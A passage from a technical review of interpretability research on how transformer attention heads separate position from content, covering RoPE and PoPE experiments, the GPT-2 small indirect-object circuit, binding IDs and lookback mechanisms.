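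Gemma-2-2B appears to use the rates in this way. Each head has 128 of them. The fastest completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in roughly 60,000, so the slowest arrows barely move over a prompt of 256 pairs. Urrutia and colleagues scored each rate as if it were a head of its own. Low frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately high ones positionally. At the highest frequencies some heads had high scores of both kinds, with nearly uniform attention. (The measurement may contribute to this evenness, since a pair is about six tokens long and the scores average attention over the whole pair, which is about one full turn of the fastest arrows.)

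One head in layer 12 had fairly high positional and symbolic scores overall. Most of the length of its keys was in the slowest planes, which explains the symbolic score. Some was spread over intermediate planes that behaved positionally. In one of these intermediate planes, the keys all pointed in roughly the same direction, as a positional mechanism requires.

Two other studies find a related pattern in other models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examines the part of the rotary score that distinguishes before from after. The share of this directional part in a head correlates with attention to the previous token at 0.53 and 0.42 in two Pythia models and 0.50 in a Llama model. In previous-token heads, the directional part is concentrated at high frequencies. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes the ratio of the size of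 the position-dependent part of a head's QK matrix to that of the position-independent part. A ratio of zero means that location can't affect the scores at any of the distances sampled, whatever the input. A high ratio means only that the head could use location, since it may ignore location on a given prompt.

Urrutia and colleagues tested whether frequency determines what a head can do by training one-layer models with a single head and a single rotation frequency. In the index task, the last token is a number and the answer is the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the last token is a symbol and the answer is the earlier token that pairs this symbol with a number. A purely symbolic head can't do the index task, because shuffling the symbols changes the right answer but not the head's output. A purely positional head can't do the retrieval task if it only passes on what it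 reads. The trained models failed the index task when the frequency was too low and the retrieval task when it was too high.

When the rate was too low, accuracy on the index task fell most for answers in the middle of the input, while too high a rate reduced retrieval accuracy most for answers near the ends.

A third task required both abilities. A symbol could occur more than once, and the model had to return the pair containing its last occurrence, so it had to use content to find the symbol and location to choose among its occurrences. A model with one rate couldn't solve this task, but a model with two rates could if one was zero and the other was not too high. A single head can thus select by location and content at once by assigning them to different planes. In the four grades of separation, this counts as shared components with distinct directions inside them.

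### Learning to follow numbers or letters

In the follow-up *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) observed the two kinds of head forming during training. They trained a small RoPE transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on each of two tasks. Every input had 17 tokens, and the model had to follow a chain of one to four hops back from the last token.

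In the number task, each number gives how many places to step back. For example, in the shortened input "C F 2 1", the final 1 leads to the 2, which leads two places further back to C, the answer. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In "C2 F5 DC GD", the final GD leads to DC, which leads to C2. The tasks have the same structure, but the number task requires stepping to a location, while the letter task requires matching a symbol.

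The model trained on numbers developed both positional and symbolic heads, while the model trained on letters developed only symbolic ones. Positional heads alone could in principle solve the number task. In the trained model, positional heads made the hops, and symbolic heads in later layers kept the answer at the last position once it had arrived, though positional heads could have done this too.

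Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure when one of its scores is high and the other low. Both scores started high in every head, because a randomly initialised head attends almost uniformly. Accuracy on each task reached its maximum only once the heads were pure. In the number task, the model learned one-hop chains first, then two-hop, three-hop and four-hop chains, as positional heads appeared one after another. In the letter task, it learned chains of all lengths at nearly the same time, when the last layer's head became symbolic. The evidence that purity matters here is mainly this timing, though the order of learning in the number task makes a coincidence less likely.

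The number model also shows why a positional score does not measure what a head writes. In one four-hop example, the last token was a 2. The heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to the correct token two places back but moved no information, because that position did not yet hold a letter. By layer 3 a letter had arrived there from an earlier hop, and the head in that layer attended to the same position and copied it.

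Selection by content should extend better to longer inputs, and Urrutia and colleagues give a geometric reason. They constructed a single-plane head for each kind of hop and calculated the gap between its highest score and the next highest, which they call the discrepancy. The positional head gives a source a score of cos(*rθ*), where *r* is the number of positions between that source and the right one. The score is 1 at the right source, but the angles go round a circle, and as the input grows some other source must come close to a whole number of turns away. For an input of length *n*, the discrepancy is at most

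min{1 − cos *θ*, 2π²/*n*²}.

For the symbolic head, the letters themselves are spread round the circle, separated by an angle *ω* equal to 2π divided by the number of letters. The discrepancy is then at most

1 − cos(*ω* − *nθ*),

and if *θ* is zero it need not shrink at all. With eight letters and a rate taken from the trained letter model, the second bound is still about 0.13 at length 100. The bound for the positional head has by then fallen to about 0.002. Both mechanisms also suffer from having more tokens among which softmax must divide attention.

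These bounds apply to heads with a single plane, but the trained models behaved similarly. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding symbols before the part that contained the answer, without changing the chain of hops. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, about 50 times the training length. The number model hardly generalized beyond its training length.

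They also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, without their reasoning modes. At 32 tokens, all three scored below 50% on numbers and above 88% on letters. At 100 tokens, they scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. These results fit the prediction, but they include only the models' answers, so they don't show that these models use positional heads for the number task. Counting back many places may be hard for other reasons.

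### Removing content from the angle

If the shared angle makes some kinds of selection hard to learn, removing content from it should help. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a modified encoding called PoPE, for Polar Coordinate Position Embedding. Each dimension of the query and key gets its own plane, and its value determines only the length of an arrow. Location alone turns the arrow. The score becomes

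*s* = Σ_c *m*_c cos(*θ*_c Δ + *δ*_c),

where *δ*_c is an adjustment that the model learns in training and then uses for every token. To keep the lengths positive, PoPE passes each value *x* through the function ln(1 + e*ˣ*). Content can now change how much a plane contributes but not which distance it favours. The score as a whole still depends on location and content together, since it adds up products of the two.

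A test of this change, called indirect indexing, requires selecting by both content and location. The model is given a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from the string, and a shift of up to 15 places left or right, and must produce the letter at that shift from the given one. In the shortened string "kTbRwm", the letter "w" and a shift of −2 lead to "b". Averaged over three training runs, models with RoPE got 11% right and models with PoPE got 95%. Applying RoPE to only half the dimensions, which lets the other half match content regardless of location, raised RoPE's accuracy to 29%.

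Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose a fairly small training set of one million examples to test how efficiently each model learns. The low score therefore reflects how easily a model learns the task with RoPE, not whether RoPE can represent a solution. The result is compatible with the finding that a single head with two rates of rotation can find the last occurrence of a symbol.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on web pages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on six standard language tests.

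| Parameters | Perplexity, RoPE | Perplexity, PoPE | Accuracy, RoPE | Accuracy, PoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 | 45.33% | 46.19% |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 | 48.76% | 48.78% |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 | 51.80% | 52.46% |

PoPE also predicted music and human DNA sequences slightly better. Its advantage was larger on long inputs. The models were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. On books up to ten times as long, the perplexity of RoPE models became much worse, while that of PoPE models stayed fairly stable. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the slowest-rotating planes, where a shift in angle caused by content matters only once the text is longer than anything in training. In the largest model, PoPE's extra arithmetic is about 6% of a layer's computation at 1,024 tokens and 17% at 4,096.

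Another of their experiments complicates the explanation for the gain on text. They replaced the function that keeps the lengths positive with a simpler one that sets negative values to zero. Content still can't affect the angle in this version, yet perplexity returned to 21.55 in the smallest model, the same as with RoPE, and rose to 18.90 in the 253-million-parameter model. Separating content from the angle was therefore not enough by itself to improve prediction, and how the lengths depend on content also matters.

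### Supplying the target position separately

Models that generate text in an arbitrary order allow a different test of whether position and content are handled separately. A left-to-right model always fills the next position, but an any-order model needs the location of the gap to fill, without access to the missing token. The usual solution is two-stream attention, which keeps two sets of vectors. The content stream records the tokens generated so far, and the query stream has access to the gap's location but not to the missing token. Researchers generally attribute the method's success to this separation of position from content.

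Pynadath and Zhang (2026), in *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention*, tested whether the separation is enough in a single stream. Their method, Decoupled RoPE, changes only the rotations. It rotates each key by its own token's position in the finished text and each query by the position the model must fill next, so the model has the target's location but no information about its content. Decoupled RoPE's separation differs from PoPE's because the content of the query and key can still shift the angle between them.

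Pynadath and Zhang compared this model with a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks while reading the text in both directions. Both had 8 million parameters and learned to produce English one character at a time. At several randomness settings, they measured what share of the words of four or more letters were real and what share of the words were distinct. The two models performed about equally well on passages of 128 characters, but the masked diffusion model was clearly better at 1,024 characters.

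Pynadath and Zhang propose that two tasks compete for attention in a single stream. Suppose a model has generated five words of "Ann baked a large apple pie" in the order "large", "pie", "Ann", "a", "baked", and must now produce "apple". The neighbouring words "large" and "pie" are probably the most useful for the prediction. But the vector at "baked" contains the fullest summary of the text, because the model generated that word last and its vector could draw on all the others. The more the model attends to "baked", the less it can attend to the neighbours. In longer texts, neighbouring words are likely to be further apart in the order of generation, so the conflict should grow.

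The drop at 1,024 characters fits this account, but Pynadath and Zhang present the conflict as a hypothesis and didn't test two-stream attention. Unlike their model, the masked diffusion model also reads the text in both directions, which could explain some of the gap. In these small models, supplying the target position separately was enough for short passages but not for long ones, and the reason isn't known.

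## Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small

Researchers have measured a location signal and a content signal separately in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, and John is its subject. A model can solve it by finding the name that occurs twice and choosing the other one.

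Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This 2022 study and the 2024 follow-ups are now dated, since they describe a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

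### The circuit, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects alone. Their donor prompts had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. In the order in which the model runs them, the main stages are:

1. **Duplicate detection.** At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Two induction heads, working with previous-token heads, attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Both kinds of head write a signal about where the first "John" stood.
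2. **S-inhibition** (S for subject). At the final token, "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend mainly to the second "John". They pass on what they find there, including the signal from the duplicate detectors.
3. **Name moving.** Also at "to", three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use the S-inhibition signal in their queries. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output.

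Wang and colleagues tested separately what the name movers write and how they select a name. To test writing, they computed what each head would add to the logits if it gave a name all its attention. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To test selection, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with values from the donor prompts, and the name movers' attention moved from "Mary" towards the first "John". The name movers will copy either name, and earlier heads largely determine which one they read.

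If the circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model did slightly better than with no extra sentence.

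The full circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they read, and backup name movers. When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It is still incomplete, because a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, leaving their logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

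### Separating the position signal from the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could write a position signal ("avoid the second name") or a token signal ("avoid John"). Both lead to "Mary" on an ordinary prompt.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues made donor prompts that changed one signal and kept the other. They changed the position signal by swapping the two names in the first clause, and the token signal by using different names. They then patched the output of all four S-inhibition heads from the donor run into the original run and let the later layers recompute. The donor prompts in this table illustrate the six conditions. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the names in the original prompt.

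| Donor prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | Original (second) | Original (John) | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom gave | Original (second) | Unrelated (Tom) | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Original (second) | Inverted (Mary) | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | Inverted (first) | Original (John) | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom gave | Inverted (first) | Unrelated (Tom) | −1.96 |
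| Mary and John … Mary gave | Inverted (first) | Inverted (Mary) | −3.16 |

The fourth row is the most informative. "Mary" is the correct answer to both the original and donor prompts, yet the model prefers "John" after the patch. If the heads had carried the answer itself, the patch would have changed nothing. They carried a signal to avoid the name that appears first, which is "Mary" in the original prompt.

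The fifth row shows that the names themselves can't explain the effect. Neither "Tom" nor "Anna" appears in the original prompt, so the patched signal can't favour "Mary" or "John" by name, yet it still reverses the model's preference.

Position is the stronger signal. Inverting it alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while inverting the token signal alone lowers it by 1.78, so position has about two and a half times the effect. The effects also nearly add up. If they were exactly additive, inverting both would give 3.55 − 4.54 − 1.78 = −2.77, and the measured value is −3.16. Wang and colleagues summarise all six results with the formula

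logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*,

where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the baseline. The formula has no constant term, and all six measured values are higher than its predictions, by 0.28 on average. That is what one would expect if components outside the four heads also favoured "Mary" slightly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since adopted the formula as part of its causal model of the task.

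Both signals affect where the name movers attend. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, rather than the name to write. The experiment therefore separates the roles of position and token identity in selecting a name, but it doesn't separate selecting a name from writing it.

Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads together, so their results show that the group carries both signals. They don't show whether each head carries both, or whether the two signals occupy different directions in the heads' output.

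The position and token signals separate more clearly one stage earlier, in the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads from prompts with a changed position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably get the token signal directly from the second "John", because they attend to it.

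### What the position signal refers to

Wang and colleagues found that the position signal does not depend on a name's index in the text. When they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which put every name at a later index, the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They expected the signal to depend mainly on the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but left the question open.

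Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In layer 5, which contains one of the circuit's induction heads, three features had a notable effect on the logit difference. All three responded to a repeated token whose first occurrence was immediately before or after the word "and".

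They tested this idea without the autoencoder by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name. One set of donor prompts used different names and added filler at the start and between the two occurrences. This changed the names' indices and the distance between occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these patches, the model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the same outputs counts as 0%. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

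The position signal therefore depends partly on a particular word. This is plausible because the induction heads read from the token after the name's first occurrence, which is "and" when the repeated name comes first. Kissane and colleagues reject the idea that the signal is a general marker for "second name in the sentence". Their result is evidence against such a marker being the whole explanation, but some other cue could account for the remaining 43%.

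Location in this circuit is relative to the word "and". A test that swaps the names but leaves "and" in place would still classify the signal as positional.

### The channel between S-inhibition heads and name movers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions that carry the signal from the S-inhibition heads to a name mover, head 9 of layer 9. They used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which can write only along a single line in the residual stream. They computed from the weights how strongly each component fed into the name mover's QK circuit. In each head, one or two components stood out. In head 6 of layer 8, the strongest component was five standard deviations above the average.

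The effect is measured as the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. This gap is normally about 0.7. Keeping only the best-matching component in each S-inhibition head left a gap of about 0.3, while keeping only the component that each head writes most strongly reduced it to 0.04. A small part of each S-inhibition head's output, not its largest part, therefore accounts for much of the name mover's preference for the correct name.

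Merullo and colleagues next replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a vector on one of these lines. Moving the vector one way along the line made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The vector came from the weights, so it contained nothing about the names in the prompt. The position signal therefore has its own direction within heads that also carry the token signal. The experiment doesn't identify a corresponding direction for the token signal, so it doesn't fully show that the two signals use separate directions.

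Because patching a subspace can produce an illusory effect, they also swapped the values in these directions between pairs of prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the model's choice in 35% of cases. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports −8% and 0% for a baseline method, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction trained for this purpose. The directions found from the weights therefore have nearly as large an effect as the trained one.

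The same channel can point to items in longer lists. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order. The correct answer is the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows and tends to choose the last object. With more than two objects, moving along a single line steered the name mover only to the first or last one. Three components together could steer it to any object in a short list. In this three-dimensional space, each object had its own region, and the regions were arranged by the objects' places in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at nine or ten objects.

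Merullo and colleagues then set these three components to the region for the correct object's place in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The researchers had to know the correct place to choose the region, so the model couldn't use this edit to solve the task alone. But the name mover could copy the right object once directed to it, so many of the original errors came from selecting the wrong object rather than from failing to write the selected one.

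The larger models that Merullo and colleagues tested, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also did worse on longer lists, though more gradually. The researchers didn't establish whether those models use the same channel.

### Models trained only on this task

GPT-2 small learned this circuit while learning to predict all kinds of text, which may have made the circuit more complicated than the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repetition of one of them and a marker at which the model predicts the answer. For example, the correct answer for "John Mary John" is "Mary". There are only six names, and the models have no MLP layers.

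A model with one layer and one head failed. It attended about equally to the two opening names, copied both and gave each a probability of about 0.5. Adhikari concludes that a single head can't both detect the right name and copy it. A model with one layer and two heads, and the same number of parameters, got every sequence right. (There are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score doesn't test generalisation.)

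The two heads divide the work differently from the heads in GPT-2 small. One writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other writes roughly the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. When the model adds these outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels. Each head both selects positions and writes to the output, so selection and writing are not split between them.

To see which head relies on position, Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged vector, which removed their identities but kept their positions. The head that writes the sum still attended to the two opening names, so it is positional. The head that writes the difference now attended mostly to the third name. When the names were distinct, it had also attended to whichever opening name was not repeated, so Adhikari describes it as combining position with context.

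That description holds only for averages over many sequences. In a one-layer model, an earlier token's attention score depends on that token, its position and the final marker. The final marker never changes, so if the opening names are "John" and "Mary", the ratio of attention between them must be the same whichever name comes third. The average can still favour the non-recurring name. When a name that attracts a lot of attention recurs, its second occurrence takes attention from both opening names, so those sequences contribute less to the average.

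Position also made the task easier to learn. Without position vectors, the two-headed model reached only about 70% accuracy, and its heads had similar attention patterns instead of dividing the work.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solves the task by passing information between layers, as GPT-2 small does. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Removing it from the values eliminated about 93%, and from the keys about 27%. The first head therefore affects both where the second head reads and what it copies.

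### The circuit in other models

Several studies find parts of the circuit in other models. In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues found one S-inhibition head that steers a name mover, again mostly through a single component. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used Wang and colleagues' comparison of position and token signals to identify S-inhibition heads in Pythia models at successive points in training. The known types of head accounted for a fairly steady share of the computation over training. In the more recent Gemma-3-4B, *Test, then Route* (2026) located ten heads in late layers that carry the choice of name to the last token. Three of them also help the model follow conditional rules.

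The match is looser for the whole circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attend to the two names. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed groups of heads from three models that have about a billion active parameters and normally prefer the correct name on nearly every prompt. The group whose removal reduced accuracy most was different in each model. Removing previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, removing S-inhibition heads cut it by 32 points in OLMo 1B, and removing name movers cut it by 18 points in OLMoE 1B-7B.

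Xu identified S-inhibition heads and name movers only by where they attend from the final token, without checking whether the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend. Some of the variation may therefore come from giving the same label to heads with different functions. Accuracy also does not capture the full effect of removing heads. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

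Even the reported baseline accuracy of GPT-2 small varies widely. Xu reports that the model prefers the correct name on 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% for Wang and colleagues, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy as 79.7%. The studies used different prompts and didn't all score the answers the same way, but Xu used the same measure as Wang and colleagues and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

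## Order markers for items in a list

In the two-name task, GPT-2 small only has to avoid the repeated name, and it does this mostly by using a signal for that name's position. A question about "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" is harder because the model must also keep track of which name goes with which food. The pairing is new to each prompt, so training can't have stored it in the weights. The model has to represent it in the residual stream as it reads, which researchers call binding.

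In most of the tasks studied so far, models appear to give "Ann" and "pie" matching labels and use these to get from one to the other. They appear to do this instead of using the simplest method, which would be to write "Ann" into the vector at "pie", where a later head could read it.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt call such a label a binding ID. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same label and, when asked about one, finds the other by matching labels. For example, they told LLaMA 30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

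In one test, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt with different people and countries. They copied the vectors at its first country into the original prompt, replacing those at "France", and held the vectors at the other names and countries fixed. When asked about Alice, the model now favoured the capital of the new country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. The model can't have matched the new country to Alice by a stored name, because the second prompt had paired that country with someone else. But the country and Alice had each been in the first pair in their original prompts.

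This also explains why the pairing stayed the same when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position indices of two names. The labels were already in the vectors and moved with them.

The labels depend little on the words they pair. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the labels in prompts with three people and three countries, accuracy fell to about chance (0.33). They then added label differences estimated from other kinds of prompt.

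| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same kind of prompt | 0.88 |
| All the people listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No labels | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The low score for biographies probably reflects their length, since a single vector is a poor guide to the label of a whole sentence.

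Feng and Steinhardt also constructed new labels by adding multiples of the estimated differences. In LLaMA 13B, these worked as long as the labels of the two pairs were far enough apart. When the labels were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two answers. The labels therefore behave more like points on a continuous scale than like separate tags. (Not every task uses them: in a multiple-choice task, another model tied each option's text directly to its letter.)

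### Steering along the order of a list

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the labels by the order of the pairs, but they didn't test whether the labels represent order. The rank direction that Dai and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B is evidence that the labels do. They identified it by taking the vectors at the box letter in the question, from 1,000 lists of seven boxes, and using principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most.

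To test whether the model uses this direction, they asked about the first box in each list and moved its vector at layer 8 along the direction in equal steps. The table shows two of their examples.

| Objects in order | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
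| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |

The step has the same direction and size for every list, so the edit contains no information about stones or boots. It changes which position the model looks up, and the model supplies the object there.

The edit is imprecise, though. In the first list the model never answers "coat", and in the second it skips "bag". Dai and colleagues attribute this to each rank covering a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. The averages are more regular, and across six kinds of sentence an object's logit tended to peak when the number of steps matched its distance from the start of the list. The researchers found similar effects in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

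The direction encodes order even when the items are unrelated. Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mentioned objects and boxes but never placed an object in a box. Each object's marker value still correlated strongly with that of the box with the same rank. An order marker can therefore pair two items when the text lists them in matching order, but it doesn't represent the relation between them.

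### Counting words instead of tokens

A language model receives an index for each token, but the index is a poor guide to the structure of a text, which is one reason for the model to work out a rank as well. A rare word may take three tokens and a common word only one, so the third word of a sentence can have many different indices.

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda looked for a signal in GPT-2 small that tracks a word's rank, meaning its place in a sequence of words. Each prompt had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a linear classifier to predict a word's rank from the residual stream at its last token, after layer 3. Even among words that ended at the same token index, the classifier's guesses leaned strongly towards the correct rank. Nanda calls such signals emergent positional embeddings, because the model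 computes them instead of receiving them with its input.

The signal was clearest for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. Nanda guesses that a head gives a high attention score to the last full stop and a lower score to each token that begins with a space, so the words' combined share of its attention grows with their number. If the scores are 3 and 1, this share rises from 12% to 21% between the first and second words but only from 45% to 49% between the sixth and seventh, so higher counts would be harder to tell apart.

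Nanda's experiment took an afternoon and didn't test whether GPT-2 small uses the signal, so the evidence is correlational. The classifier may also have relied partly on the index, which was correlated with rank across the prompts, or on whether a word's last token began with a space. Dai and colleagues have stronger evidence for rank, since they varied the index separately in their filler tests and also found that the direction affects answers.

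### Heads that pass on a position and heads that fetch a value

Dai and colleagues studied vectors in the question, so their results don't show which components carry the marker and which act on it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads that the original Llama 7B uses for a similar task with seven boxes. They used path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small, and found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, counting a head twice if it acts at two tokens.

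1. **Structure readers** act at the earlier mention of the box and collect information from its clause.
2. **Position detectors** act at the box letter in the question and pick up this information.
3. **Position transmitters** carry it to the last token.
4. **Value fetchers**, also at the last token, use it in their queries to attend to the right object, which they then copy to the output.

The full model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. The circuit did equally well when the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with averages, while random circuits of the same size scored about zero.

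Prakash and colleagues determined what each group carries by replacing its output on an original prompt with its output on a donor prompt. For example, the original prompt might be "The pen is in Box X, the cup is in Box Y, the key is in Box Z. Box X contains the", and the donor prompt might put a hat, a map and a ring in Boxes A, B and C. Experimenters can then choose the donor's question so that each signal the group might carry leads to a different answer.

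| Signal tested | Box in the donor's question | Answer after patching if the heads carry the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Object | B | map |
| Box letter | Y | cup |
| Position | C | key |

In the last row, "key" is the object in the original list at the position the donor's question refers to. It is not the answer to either prompt.

For each group and signal, they trained a mask to select the heads whose patching produced the predicted answer. They also measured the full model's accuracy after removing each group.

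| Group | Heads | Signal | Heads selected for it | Accuracy without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Not identified | – | 0.58 |
| Position detectors | 20 | Position | 14 | 0.04 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Position | 5 | 0.23 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Object | 40 | 0.19 |

Removing either the position transmitters or the value fetchers leaves the model close to chance, so these accuracies don't show how their roles differ. Patching the transmitters, however, can redirect the model to another object in the original list, while patching the fetchers brings in an object from the donor.

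This comes close to separate components for place and word. In the published lists of heads, the first three groups overlap, but no value fetcher belongs to any of them. The value fetchers do make the final read, however, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. The division also varies between related models. Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit again in Goat-7B, a version of Llama 7B with further training on arithmetic, and five of the heads listed as value fetchers in Llama 7B appear there as position transmitters. (The mask selected only 15 of the 28 transmitters in Goat-7B as carrying position, so these five may be doing something else.)

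Goat-7B was right 82% of the time, and Prakash and colleagues tested which stage had improved. They copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into Llama 7B, on the same prompt. The position transmitters' outputs raised Llama 7B's accuracy substantially, which suggests that many of its errors came from reading from the wrong position. The value fetchers' outputs raised it to Goat-7B's level. That result is harder to interpret, because a fetcher's output depends both on where the head reads and on what it copies.

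### The lookback mechanism

In the 2025 study of character beliefs, Prakash and colleagues describe how a model uses a marker to retrieve a word, a process they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of the marker. One copy, the address, stays beside information that may be used later, and the other, the pointer, goes to the token where that information will be used. A head at this later token forms its query from the pointer and matches it with a key formed from the address. The head then copies the information stored beside the address to the later token.

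An induction circuit also matches a query to a key that an earlier head prepared, but its query comes from the current token, while in a lookback both the query and the key come from copies of something earlier in the text. Lookbacks suit a model that reads from left to right, because it can store addresses throughout a story without knowing which question will follow.

Suppose that Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are:

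1. **Marking.** The model gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order among items of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The markers for characters and containers are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. **Attaching.** In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, together with the marker for the coffee itself.
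3. **Copying to the question.** The question names Carla and the cup, and copies of their markers reach the final token by layer 34.
4. **Matching.** These copies match the ones at "coffee", and the model retrieves the drink's marker. The final token now holds "second drink" but not the word.
5. **Fetching.** Between layers 52 and 56, the model matches this marker with the one at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

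The model therefore reads from "coffee" twice, for its rank and then for its content.

The final-token patch described earlier separates the pointer from the content. It transfers only the donor's place at layers 34 to 52, and the donor's word after layer 56.

Another experiment changed the markers at the drinks but not the drinks themselves. The donor was the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors at the same words, which gave each drink the markers of the opposite place. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when they replaced the vectors in layers 33 to 38.

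They also tested whether the answer depends on a match between two copies. They patched the characters and containers with vectors from a story that introduces them in reverse order. If the change spreads to both the drinks and the question, the copies still match and the answer should not change. If they hold the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the question's copies change, and these should match the wrong drink. The model's answer switched to the other drink in layers 20 to 34, and only when the vectors at the drinks were fixed. The answer therefore depends on which address a marker matches, not on the marker alone.

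### Place first, word later

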